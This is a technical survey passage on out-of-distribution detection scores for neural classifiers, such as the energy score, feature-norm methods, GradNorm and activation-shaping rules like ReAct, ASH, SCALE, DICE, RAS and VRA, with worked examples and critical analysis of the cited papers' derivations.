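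Any score that reduces a feature to one number gives many different features the same value, so ties alone are not a defect. Ties between features that differ only in the null space are more serious, because no function of the logits can break them. But the existence of a null space does not show that real OOD features differ from ID features mainly in those directions, and the derivation does not estimate how often they do.

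Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried to reduce the problem during training. They added a linear layer that compresses the feature before the head, and penalties that increase the smallest singular value or make the singular values more equal. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, these techniques raised the average AUROC of an existing method, Dream-OOD, from 91.6% to 93.1% and cut FPR95 from 40% to about 36%.

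It is not obvious why the extra layer should help, because it has its own null space. Anything it discards is still missing from the logits, so the blind directions have only moved back one layer. Any gain must come from how the rest of the network adapts during training. All of these remedies require retraining the network.

### When the energy score does follow the density

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give conditions under which an energy score ranks inputs exactly by density. Each class must follow a normal distribution, all classes must have the same covariance matrix Σ and be equally common, and the logit for a class with mean μᵢ must be

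−½ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

The energy score is then the log-density plus a constant. If some classes are more common than others, weighting the terms of the sum restores the result.

An ordinary classifier head does not satisfy the last condition, even if the classes are perfectly normal. Expanding the square gives a term −½zᵀΣ⁻¹z that is the same for every class. The softmax cancels it, so a linear head can produce the correct class probabilities without it. But the energy score does not cancel it, and for such a head

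S(z) = log p(z) + ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant

Morteza and Li illustrate their argument with two one-dimensional classes that have means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1. For these classes, the scores are as follows:

| z | Density | Top probability | Energy, linear head | Energy, quadratic logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.50 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 1.00 | 6.00 | −2.00 |
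| 6 | 0.00007 | 1.00 | 10.00 | −8.00 |

The density at 6 is about 3,000 times lower than at 2, yet the linear head gives 6 a much higher energy score. The ordinary score would be sound here only if zᵀΣ⁻¹z were the same for every feature, ID or OOD, that is, if all features had the same length after rescaling by the covariance.

Morteza and Li therefore estimate the means and covariance from training features and compute their score, GEM, from the quadratic logits instead. On CIFAR-100, GEM raised AUROC from 79.6% to 82.7%. On CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 91.9% to 93.2%, but FPR95 worsened from 33% to 37%.

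Following the density more closely does not guarantee better detection either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted one normal distribution per class to ResNet-50 features from ImageNet-1K. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, the model fit ID features worse, but OOD detection steadily improved.

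They also give a simple example in which ID data are normal with mean 0 and OOD data are normal with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the ID mean far to the left reaches 92.1%, because it ranks smaller values as more in-distribution, which matches the ranking by likelihood ratio.

### How feature length enters the energy score

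The extra term ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z is half a squared length, so the energy score of a linear head favours long features more than the density would justify. This helps detection if ID features are longer than OOD features and hurts it if they are shorter.

The same dependence appears without any assumption about normal distributions. Each logit is

ℓᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight vector for class i and θᵢ is the angle between it and the feature. Ignoring the biases, doubling the length of z doubles every logit. Logits of 5, 1 and 0.5 become 10, 2 and 1, and the energy score rises from 5.03 to 10.0005, although the feature points in the same direction and the predicted class is the same. If the logits average zero, as they do when the rows of W sum to zero and there are no biases, a longer feature always has a higher energy score, unless all its logits are equal.

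LogitGap also depends on the feature norm, because doubling the norm doubles the gaps between logits. Like the energy score, it can therefore rank a long feature with mediocre class alignment above a short, well-aligned one.

The energy score's performance varies widely between networks. In tests by Guglielmo and Masana on ImageNet-1K, its AUROC was 84% on ResNet-50, 72% on ViT-B/16 and 59% on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. This is consistent with the score depending on properties the training loss does not control, though these networks differ in many other ways.

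### Why OOD features tend to be shorter

Many researchers have observed that OOD images tend to have shorter features than ID images. The simplest explanation is that training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, lengthens the features of training images. When the network already gives the correct class the highest score, lengthening the feature reduces the loss. In the example above, doubling the length reduces the loss from 0.029 to 0.0005. OOD images are not part of training, so nothing directly lengthens their features. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes this effect, but also notes that unrecognisable images can strongly activate a network's filters. Its method makes artificial OOD images from ID ones and takes the norm from the block of layers where the ratio of ID norm to artificial OOD norm is largest,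 which may not be the last block.

Park and colleagues object that weight decay shrinks features overall, yet ID and OOD features remain separated. This rules out the idea that ID features must keep growing. The objection seems less damaging to a relative version of the explanation, in which weight decay shortens all features but cross-entropy still keeps ID features longer than OOD ones.

Park and colleagues explain the norm as the confidence of a second classifier hidden in the network. This classifier computes its logits after replacing every positive weight in the head with 1 and every other weight with −1. If training is successful enough, the units active for an image will be those with positive weights for its class, so the hidden classifier's logit for that class will be the sum of all activations. When activations are never negative, this sum is the feature's L1 norm, the sum of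 its absolute values. Park and colleagues also show that earlier layers contain similar classifiers.

For a feature (3, 0, 2, 1) and a class with weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1), the signs of the weights are (1, −1, 1, 1), so the hidden logit is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is also the feature's L1 norm. A second class with weights (−0.2, 0.7, 0.4, −0.6) has the hidden logit −3 + 2 − 1 = −2. The hidden classifier therefore assigns high confidence to the first class, and its largest logit equals the feature norm.

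Park and colleagues conclude that OOD features have smaller norms because classifiers are less confident on OOD inputs. For low confidence to imply a small norm, however, the activation pattern of OOD images must also roughly match some class. Their theorem shows that the norm is never smaller than a hidden logit, but it can be much larger if the signs do not match. With the same two classes, the feature (3, 4, 0, 1) has a norm of 8, but its hidden logits are both 0, so the hidden classifier gives both classes equal probability. A rough match is plausible for near-OOD images but harder to justify for images that resemble none of the classes.

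The experiments support part of the account. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden classifiers became more accurate during training, and the difference between the norm and the hidden confidence shrank. Park and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on the same pictures with several kinds of labels. After training, the norm separated OOD pictures from training pictures when the labels were the ordinary ones, when every picture had its own label, and even when the labels were random and binary, but not when all pictures had the same label. So the norm seems to depend on the network learning to tell pictures apart, whatever the classes are.

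Separating OOD pictures from new ID pictures, as a detector must, was harder than separating them from training pictures. The ability carried over to new ID pictures only when pictures with the same label had something in common, and it did not carry over when labels were random.

Other explanations use neural collapse, a regular geometric arrangement that features form late in training. Some researchers instead derive norms from a density model.

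### The negative-aware norm

Park and colleagues argue that the ordinary norm misses half of the evidence. A hidden logit is high when the activations with positive weights are large and those with negative weights are near zero. The norm measures the first property, but an activation that is correctly off adds nothing to it. Their negative-aware norm, NAN, therefore divides the L1 norm by the number of active entries:

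NAN(z) = ‖z‖₁ / (number of entries of z above zero)

For activations that are never negative, the NAN is the average size of the active ones. A feature with 100 active entries averaging 2 has an L1 norm of 200 and a NAN of 2. A feature with 400 active entries averaging 0.6 has a larger L1 norm, 240, but a NAN of only 0.6. In the networks that Park and colleagues studied, ID pictures tended to produce fewer active entries than OOD pictures.

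The table shows the effect of the division on average AUROC and FPR95, in percent:

| ID dataset | L1 norm: AUROC | L1 norm: FPR95 | NAN: AUROC | NAN: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 43.0 | 94.9 | 30.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 58.0 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 31.6 |

On ImageNet-1K, the plain norm's AUROC of 58% is only slightly better than guessing. When an in-distribution picture was paired with an OOD picture, the OOD picture had the longer feature about 42% of the time. Park and colleagues infer that the number of inactive entries accounts for most of the detection there. That is a good argument for NAN, but it weakens the original claim, since a norm that behaved like a classifier's confidence should have detected far more. The ImageNet network was also unusual, because its backbone was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class pictures together, and Park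 and colleagues trained the head afterwards. The plain norm may do better on a standard classifier.

NAN also shares a weakness with other confidence scores. On photographs of textures, its AUROC was 88%, while a detector based on distances between features reached 97%. Park and colleagues attribute the weakness to overconfidence on far-OOD images.

Long features are also a problem for density-based detectors. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that a perfect picture of a cat could look OOD because its feature is unusually long. It therefore scales all features to the same length before estimating their density.

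A short feature counts as evidence of OOD under the energy score, but *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that it can count as evidence of ID under the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature is from the nearest class mean, relative to the covariance. When the researchers artificially shortened OOD features, the detector accepted more of them as ID, and at about half the original length it accepted them all. Scaling features to equal length reduced this dependence on length and greatly improved detection. The paper suggests that detectors based on the norm may need special training schemes.

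A feature with a large norm is not necessarily far from the boundary between two classes, either. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) compares a feature's distance from the origin, which is its norm, with its distance from that boundary. The paper revises LogitNorm, a training loss that normalises the logits, and identifies two ways in which LogitNorm makes features collapse.

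### GradNorm

GradNorm, a score that Rui Huang, Andrew Geng and Yixuan Li proposed in 2021, combines the feature norm with the network's output. It measures how strongly the head's weights would change if one tried to make the prediction more uniform. The quantity to reduce is D(u‖p), the same KL divergence that appeared in the formula for the energy score. Its derivative with respect to logit i is pᵢ − 1/K, and the derivative of that logit with respect to the weight on activation j is zⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is (pᵢ − 1/K)zⱼ. Adding up the absolute values over all weights gives

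GradNorm(x) = ‖z‖₁ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/K|

Computing the score doesn't require backpropagation, even though its definition involves a gradient. The second factor is zero for a uniform prediction and approaches 2(1 − 1/K) for a fully confident one. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.66, and logits of 10, 2 and 1 give 1.332, just below the maximum of 1.333. The second factor is almost constant among confident predictions, so GradNorm ranks them almost entirely by feature norm. It will therefore do badly on OOD images that the network classifies confidently if their feature norms are large.

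The formula avoids two weaknesses of the energy score. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change its value, because the probabilities stay the same. Its value can also change when features move within the null space of W, which doesn't affect the probabilities but usually changes ‖z‖₁. This helps only if OOD features are shorter in those directions.

The feature norm appears even more directly in the gradient of the energy score itself. The gradient for each weight is pᵢzⱼ, and since the probabilities sum to one, the absolute values of these gradients add up to ‖z‖₁.

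### Uncertainty about the class and membership of the distribution

Li and colleagues object that any score based on logits measures whether the network is uncertain about which class to choose, when the task is to tell whether the input comes from another distribution. An ID image can be ambiguous, and an OOD image can fit one of the classes very well. They raise a similar objection to feature-based methods, which measure whether a feature is far from those seen in training.

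Their clearest demonstration is a ResNet-18 that learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The task didn't require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, and the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

Larger networks have similar problems. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should not give any one label high confidence. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with OOD pictures from ImageNet-OOD, logit-based methods had an AUROC of only around 60%. On striped textures, which are OOD, these methods did about as well as guessing. Across 14 ImageNet networks and several OOD datasets, the average FPR95 of logit-based scores, including the energy score, was over 60%. Language models can have the same problem. One trained to judge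 whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other language datasets as in-distribution at the usual threshold.

In principle, the energy score should handle pictures of several objects better than the maximum softmax probability. If the logits change from (10, 2, 1) to (10, 10, 1), the top probability falls from almost 1 to 0.5, but the energy score rises from 10.0005 to 10.69. This advantage depends on the second logit rising while the first stays high. If the average logit is fixed, the energy score depends only on the softmax probabilities, so the objection applies to it directly.

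A defender of these scores can answer that a detector only has to rank inputs well, not estimate the probability that an input is OOD. Class uncertainty is useful if it is usually higher for OOD inputs, and Li and colleagues themselves describe the maximum softmax probability as still highly competitive. Rejecting an ambiguous ID picture may also be acceptable in practice, since the network is more likely to misclassify it. The experiments with random labels suggest that the feature norm, at least, can carry information that is not about the correct class.

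This answer does not help with the dogs, where the feature lacks the information. The main disagreement is therefore about how common such cases are. Li and colleagues estimated this by training a linear classifier on examples of both ID and OOD features to separate the two. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based method. For ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, that error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The estimate is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

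The same experiment partly supports the defender. The linear classifier did much better than the best existing score, so the features contained much information that the scores did not use. Li and colleagues recovered a good part of it by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four networks. For these networks, then, much of the failure comes from the score rather than the classifier's features, and a better function of the features could in principle correct it.

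But they needed OOD pictures to choose the directions. For a small vision transformer, the directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Li and colleagues recommend developing detectors that try to estimate directly how likely an input is to be OOD. For a frozen network, that means assuming something about what OOD features look like. They doubt that any set of examples will be representative in applications such as driving, where the unfamiliar inputs differ each time.

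## Clipping, pruning and scaling activations by rule

Since 2021, researchers have proposed a series of simple rules that improve the energy score by changing the activations or weights from which it is computed. Most of these rules began with a plot of how ID and OOD activations differ in one or two networks. To compare them, take a feature with six activations and the head's weights for one class:

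z = (1, 0.4, 4, 0, 2, 0.6)

w = (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1, −0.6)

Ignoring the bias, the logit for this class is 3.4.

### The rules on one example

ReAct clips large activations at a threshold c:

f(zᵢ) = min(zᵢ, c)

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) plotted the average activation of every unit in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet pictures, but varied widely, with sharp peaks, for OOD pictures of plants and animals. They reasoned that these peaks make the network overconfident, so they capped activations at a value c. They set c to the 90th percentile of ID activations, which worked best of the seven percentiles they tried with random-noise images as validation data.

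BFAct, which Kong and Li proposed in 2023, replaces the sharp corner with a smooth curve. Zhao and colleagues write it in a form equivalent to

f(zᵢ) = zᵢ / √(1 + (zᵢ/t)²ᴺ)

As the activation grows, the output levels off at t if N = 1 but falls back towards zero if N is larger, so the function is then no longer just smooth clipping. For N = 2 and t = 1.5, an activation of 2 becomes 0.98 and an activation of 4 becomes 0.56.

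ASH removes small activations instead. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that large networks represent a picture with far more detail than classification needs, so one can simplify the feature at little cost. ASH sets every activation below a chosen percentile of that picture's own activations to zero. It has three versions, where Q is the sum of all activations before pruning and Q_p is the sum of the survivors:

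- ASH-P leaves the survivors as they are.
- ASH-B sets each of the n survivors to Q/n.
- ASH-S multiplies the survivors by exp(r), where r = Q/Q_p.

Pruning half of the activations in the example leaves 1, 4 and 2. Then Q = 8, Q_p = 7, r = 1.14 and exp(r) = 3.14.

Djurisic and colleagues chose the exponential because it performed best. Multiplying by r gave an average FPR95 of 36.7% on ImageNet, against 22.8% with exp(r). They also tried replacing the unpruned activations with random values between 0 and 10. With 65% of activations pruned, this reached an AUROC of 90.8%, compared with 86.2% for the plain energy score. Much of the useful information therefore seems to lie in which activations are largest.

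SCALE multiplies all activations by exp(r) and prunes none. Apart from the effect of biases, this leaves the predicted class unchanged. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed SCALE in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, after analysing ASH and concluding that its scaling helped but its pruning did harm.

*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) changes the head and leaves the feature unchanged. A unit's contribution to a logit is its weight times its activation. In a CIFAR-10 network, only some of the units contributed much to the "airplane" logit for pictures of airplanes, but pictures of house numbers also erratically triggered many of the other units. DICE therefore averages each weight's contribution over ID pictures, keeps the weights with the largest averages, and sets the rest to zero. If every activation in the example averages 1 on ID pictures, the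 average contributions equal the weights, and keeping the top three leaves the weights 0.8, 0.4 and 1.

| Rule | Feature | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.4, 4, 0, 2, 0.6) | 3.40 |
| ReAct, c = 1.5 | (1, 0.4, 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0.6) | 2.40 |
| BFAct, t = 1.5, N = 1 | (0.83, 0.39, 1.40, 0, 1.20, 0.56) | 1.97 |
| ASH-P, half pruned | (1, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0) | 3.60 |
| ASH-B, half pruned | (2.67, 0, 2.67, 0, 2.67, 0) | 5.33 |
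| ASH-S, half pruned | (3.14, 0, 12.54, 0, 6.27, 0) | 11.29 |
| SCALE, same percentile | (3.14, 1.25, 12.54, 0, 6.27, 1.88) | 10.66 |
| DICE, half the weights dropped | (1, 0.4, 4, 0, 2, 0.6) | 2.96 |

ReAct cuts the activation of 4 to 1.5, while ASH-S enlarges it to 12.5. A higher logit is not better in itself, and both rules improved detection on the same ResNet-50 benchmark. ReAct raised the energy score's average AUROC from 86.2% to 93.0%, and ASH-S raised it to 95.1%.

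### ReAct and skewed activations

To explain why clipping works, Sun and colleagues modelled ID activations as a rectified Gaussian, a normal distribution with its negative values set to zero. For OOD activations they used a rectified skewed normal distribution with a heavier right tail. They calculated how much clipping lowers the average activation and showed that the reduction grows with spread and skew.

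For example, suppose the ID and OOD distributions both peak at 0.5 and have a scale of 0.5, and the OOD distribution has a skewness parameter of −0.4 (a heavier right tail, in their convention). Clipping at 1 lowers the average ID activation from 0.54 to 0.50 and the average OOD activation from 0.82 to 0.69. The OOD reduction is about three times as large, as Sun and colleagues predict, but the OOD average is still higher. A score that simply increased with activation size would therefore still rank the average OOD picture above the average ID picture. Something else must make ID pictures score higher, presumably the match between their activations and the weights of a class, which the model leaves out.

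Extending the argument from activations to logits requires another assumption, that each class's weights have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every weight can ensure this without changing the softmax probabilities. As explained earlier, however, this can change how the energy score ranks pictures. The assumption also conflicts with the tendency of the weight vectors to sum to zero across classes, because the class totals then also sum to zero and cannot all be positive. Sun and colleagues say the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they do not impose it in their main experiments.

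They also suggest that batch normalisation, which many networks use, causes the high OOD activations. It rescales activations using averages from the training data, and these averages are wrong for OOD pictures. When they recomputed the averages from a batch of OOD pictures, the peaks disappeared and AUROC rose above 98% on three of four datasets. A detector couldn't do this in practice, because it doesn't know in advance which pictures are OOD. Networks trained with two other kinds of normalisation showed similar peaks, so batch normalisation cannot be the whole cause.

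### DICE and variance

Sun and Li explain DICE by its effect on variance. A logit is a sum of contributions. If these are independent, the variance of the logit is the sum of their variances, so dropping some of them reduces it by

Var(before) − Var(after) = Σ σᵢ²

where the sum runs over the dropped contributions. With less random variation, the score distributions should overlap less.

The formula is correct, but it holds for both ID and OOD images, whichever contributions one drops. Sun and Li's own experiments show that dropping contributions at random is not enough. On ImageNet, dropping 70% of the weights at random gave an FPR95 of 76%, worse than the 58% of the unaltered energy score. Dropping the 70% with the smallest contributions gave 35%.

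The difference between the average ID and OOD scores must therefore persist when weights are removed. On CIFAR-100, Sun and Li found that the difference between the average largest logits for ID and OOD inputs grew from 6.67 without DICE to between 7.28 and 8.04 at the five sparsity levels they tried. This measurement supports their account, but the increase doesn't follow from the formula.

### SCALE's theorem

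Xu and colleagues model both ID and OOD activations as rectified Gaussians. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation before rectification. They prove that if

μ_ID / σ_ID > μ_OOD / σ_OOD

then, for some range of percentiles, the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID pictures than for OOD pictures. This share is Q_p/Q, the inverse of r.

The reason is that the share depends only on μ/σ. When the mean is large relative to the spread, the activations are fairly even, so the top few hold less of the total. Suppose μ/σ is 1 for ID pictures and 0.5 for OOD pictures, and we use the 85th percentile. The top 15% of activations then hold 35% of the ID total and 44% of the OOD total:

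| | Share held by top 15% | r | SCALE multiplies by | Pruning removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 35% | 2.83 | 16.9 | 65% of the total |
| OOD | 44% | 2.26 | 9.6 | 56% of the total |

Scaling thus raises ID scores more than OOD scores, whereas pruning lowers ID scores more than OOD scores. Xu and colleagues therefore kept the scaling step of ASH-S and dropped the pruning step. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, the change raised AUROC on near-OOD data from 79.6% to 81.4% and left it almost unchanged on far-OOD data, at about 96.5%.

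The assumptions hold only roughly. Xu and colleagues ran a chi-square test on six datasets to check that activations before rectification are Gaussian, and took average p-values above 0.05 as support. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, but they would be about 0.5 if the activations were Gaussian, so many images seem to depart from the Gaussian assumption.

The theorem also doesn't explain which percentile works best. SCALE's AUROC rose up to the 85th percentile and then fell. Xu and colleagues partly attribute this to a factor in the theorem, C(p), which they say starts to fall near the 95th percentile. But their formula for C(p) is the mean of a standard normal variable above its p-th percentile, which rises with p, from 1.55 at the 85th percentile to 2.06 at the 95th. Their other suggestion, that too few activations remain at high percentiles to estimate r reliably, seems more plausible.

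The evidence on pruning also conflicts. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more. Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning 60% of activations, with no scaling, raised average AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0%. Both used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, but with different OOD datasets.

### Testing the condition

Guglielmo and Masana checked SCALE's condition on the four main OpenOOD setups and found that it failed in three. They also directly measured Q_p/Q, the largest activations' share of the total. In those three setups, this share was smaller for OOD images than for ID images at most percentiles, the reverse of what SCALE requires.

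The difference seems to come from the networks. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each picture's activations by size and averaged the results. In the ResNet-18 networks used for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, OOD pictures had weaker top activations than ID pictures. In the ResNet-50 used for ImageNet-1K, OOD pictures had stronger top activations, which agrees with the peaks Sun and colleagues saw in the same architecture. ReAct and SCALE were both motivated by observations that may not hold in a smaller network of the same family.

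If the theorem accounted for SCALE's success, SCALE should do worse than pruning in the three setups where the condition fails, which are presumably those with ResNet-18. The table gives the average AUROC that Guglielmo and Masana report, in percent, with each method at its tuned percentile:

| ID dataset | Energy score | ASH-P | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
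| ImageNet-200 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 84.0 | 85.4 | 90.4 |

SCALE does worse only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, it beats both pruning and the plain energy score. Pruning also helps slightly on ImageNet-1K, where it should hurt. Tuning may have found one of the few percentiles at which the condition's conclusion still holds, but if so, the theorem gives little guidance before tuning. The theorem seems to describe one way scaling can help, probably not the only one.

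### When activations can be negative

The scaling factor also relies on activations never being negative. When that holds, Q_p cannot exceed Q, so r is at least 1 and exp(r) is at least e (about 2.72). With negative activations, r can take almost any value, and the factor no longer measures how evenly the activation is spread. For example, keeping the top half of the feature (3, 1, −1, −2.5) gives Q = 0.5 and Q_p = 4, so r = 0.125 and the factor is 1.13. If the last activation is −4 instead, r becomes −0.25 and the factor falls to 0.78, which shrinks the feature instead of scaling it up.

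Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the best-performing ImageNet networks. Eight of them produce negative activations in the penultimate layer because they use activation functions, such as GELU, that let some negative values through.

Most of the collapse of ASH-S on ViT-B/16, described earlier, seems to come from pruning. The scaling factor cannot be the main cause, because ASH-P lacks it and does just as badly, with an AUROC of 22%. SCALE, which has the factor but doesn't prune, still reaches 69%, close to the plain energy score, and improves on that score on ConvNeXt-B. ASH removes the lowest values, so it discards strongly negative activations along with the small ones. A strongly negative activation with a negative weight adds to a logit, just as a large positive activation does with a positive weight. Djurisic and colleagues deliberately pruned by value because the penultimate layer in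 their networks had no negative values.

### RAS: replacing the values and keeping the order

Guglielmo and Masana propose RAS (Ranked Activation Shift), a rule with no percentile to tune. RAS sorts the activations of each training picture by size and averages them rank by rank to get a profile of a typical ID feature. For a new picture, RAS replaces the largest activation with the first value of the profile, the next largest with the second value, and so on.

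If the profile is (3, 1.5, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the feature in the example becomes (1, 0.5, 3, 0.3, 1.5, 0.7), and the logit changes from 3.4 to 2.62. After RAS, every picture has the same activation values in a different order, so the feature norm is identical for all pictures and no longer carries any information about them. RAS still improved on the plain energy score in all eight combinations of dataset and network that Guglielmo and Masana tested, including ViT-B/16 and two ConvNeXt models. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, ReAct and SCALE did better than RAS.

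ReAct lowers activations that are too high. To see whether this is the only useful direction, Guglielmo and Masana tested one version of RAS that only lowers activations above the profile and another that only raises those below it. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points:

| ID dataset | Lowering only | Raising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
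| CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet-1K | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

Lowering activations and raising them both improve OOD detection on average, so excessively high activations cannot be the only problem. On CIFAR-10, however, the average gain from raising them is tiny, and detection gets worse on two of the six OOD datasets.

The improvement came from narrowing the spread of the energy scores, not from moving their averages apart. On ImageNet-1K, the standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID pictures and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD pictures. This more than made up for the smaller difference between the mean ID and OOD scores, which fell from 4.85 to 4.39. The analyses of ReAct and SCALE cover only changes in averages, so they would miss an effect like this.

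### Explaining a rule and deriving one

Explaining an existing rule is easier than deriving one, because it only requires finding assumptions under which the rule should help. Many other rules may be justified in the same way. DICE's variance formula applies equally to dropping weights at random, which makes detection worse. ReAct's analysis would support almost any function that reduces large activations more than small ones, and doesn't determine where to clip. SCALE's theorem supports multiplying by any increasing function of r, but the exponential comes from ASH, where it performed better than the one alternative it was compared with.

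Researchers still design rules in this way. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) plotted statistics of a ResNet-50's activations before the network averages them over the picture, and saw that they differed between ID and OOD pictures. Their method clips these statistics, adds them up and multiplies the energy score by the total. Adding the total to the score worked about as well with the best settings but was more sensitive to them, so they chose multiplication.

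A derivation starts with the distributions and an objective, and the function follows from them. We can try this with the distributions that Sun and colleagues assumed for ReAct. With the same parameters as before, the log-likelihood ratio for an activation z above 0.5 is

log Λ(z) = −0.98 (z − 0.5)²

This is about −0.24 for an activation of 1, −2.2 for 2 and −12 for 4. Clipping at 1 gives all three activations the same value, which discards strong evidence that the picture is OOD. Clipping therefore doesn't follow from the assumptions used to explain it. It may still be a good choice before the energy score, since the best way to transform activations depends on the score that follows.

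Explanations are still useful when they give a condition that others can check, as SCALE's does. Rules found by trial and error may also come close to what a derivation would give. Zhao and colleagues compared ReAct, BFAct and VRA-P, which clips large activations and sets small ones to zero, with a shape they had optimised for a ResNet-50. All three roughly approximated it, although the optimised shape reversed the sign of small activations.

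## Choosing the shape by optimising the gap between means

According to the analysis of ReAct, clipping works because it lowers the average OOD activation more than the average ID activation. If detection depends on the gap between these averages, one can look for the function that widens it most instead of trying out clipping thresholds. *VRA* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) does this for individual activations, and OptFS (Zhao and colleagues) does it for the largest logit.

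### The VRA objective

VRA stands for Variational Rectified Activation. Let g be the shaping function, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over ID and OOD activations. Xu and colleagues choose g to minimise

E₀[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ (E₀[g(z)] − E₁[g(z)])

The second term rewards a wide gap, and λ sets its weight. The first term penalises changes to ID activations, which keeps g close to the identity function, the function that leaves every activation unchanged. Without this penalty, the gap could grow without limit.

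Written as an integral, the objective adds up the following quantity over all values of z:

(g − z)² p₀ − 2λ g (p₀ − p₁)

Since g can take any value at each z, we can minimise this separately at every point. The derivative with respect to g is 2(g − z)p₀ − 2λ(p₀ − p₁), which is zero when

g*(z) = z + λ (1 − p₁(z)/p₀(z))

The fraction is the inverse of the likelihood ratio Λ(z). The function therefore raises activations that are more common among ID pictures and lowers those that are more common among OOD pictures. It can raise an activation by at most λ but can lower one without limit.

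Xu and colleagues prove that g* widens the gap by at least E₀[(g*(z) − z)²]/2λ. Substituting the solution gives the exact increase, which is twice as large:

λ ∫ (p₀ − p₁)²/p₀ dz

This integral can be infinite. Take the earlier example with normal ID activations and Laplace OOD activations, and set λ to 0.1. Then g* raises an activation of 0.44 to 0.47 and leaves 1.03 unchanged, but lowers 2 to 1.00 and 3 to −123. Further out, the ratio p₁/p₀ grows so quickly that the integral diverges, and the objective has no minimum. The penalty depends only on ID pictures, so changing values that they almost never take adds almost nothing to it. Xu and colleagues assume that the average of g² over ID activations is finite, which is not true of g* here.

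For a single activation and a large λ, g* ranks values almost exactly as the likelihood ratio does. This agreement no longer holds when a detector sums many activations. An activation of 3 contributes −7.14 to the ideal sum of log-ratios but about −1,261λ to a sum of g* values, so a single outlier can determine the result.

### The three-piece version

Because the solution requires p₁, Xu and colleagues used histograms to estimate both densities for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and several OOD datasets, and looked at the resulting shape. It lowered small and large activations and raised those in between. They imitated it with a simple function that Zhao and colleagues call VRA-P:

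- 0 if z < α
- z if α ≤ z ≤ β
- β if z > β

With α = 0, this is ReAct. A variant called VRA+ adds a constant γ to the middle activations. It does not preserve the order of activations, because one just below β becomes almost β + γ, while one just above β becomes β.

The derivation suggests this shape but does not determine the thresholds, and λ no longer appears. Xu and colleagues set α and β to quantiles of the ID activations, for example the 60th and 95th percentiles on CIFAR-10, and chose the quantiles using images of random noise.

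On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and the energy score, VRA-P reached an average AUROC of 94.6% and VRA+ reached 95.0%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct. The lower threshold seems to matter more on some other networks. On VGG-16, for example, ReAct reduced AUROC from 88.2% to 83.7%, while VRA-P raised it to 92.6%.

On CIFAR-100, VRA-P raised the energy score's AUROC from 81.2% to 88.7%. *VRA* lists 90.2% in its main comparison, but that figure matches the result with ODIN, a different score that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input image.

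Xu and colleagues also tested an even cruder function, which sets every activation above α to α and the rest to zero. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.6, its AUROC was 95.8%, better than the plain energy score (94.6%) and not far below VRA-P (96.5%). With α = 0.8 it fell to 93.3%, so the threshold has to be chosen carefully.

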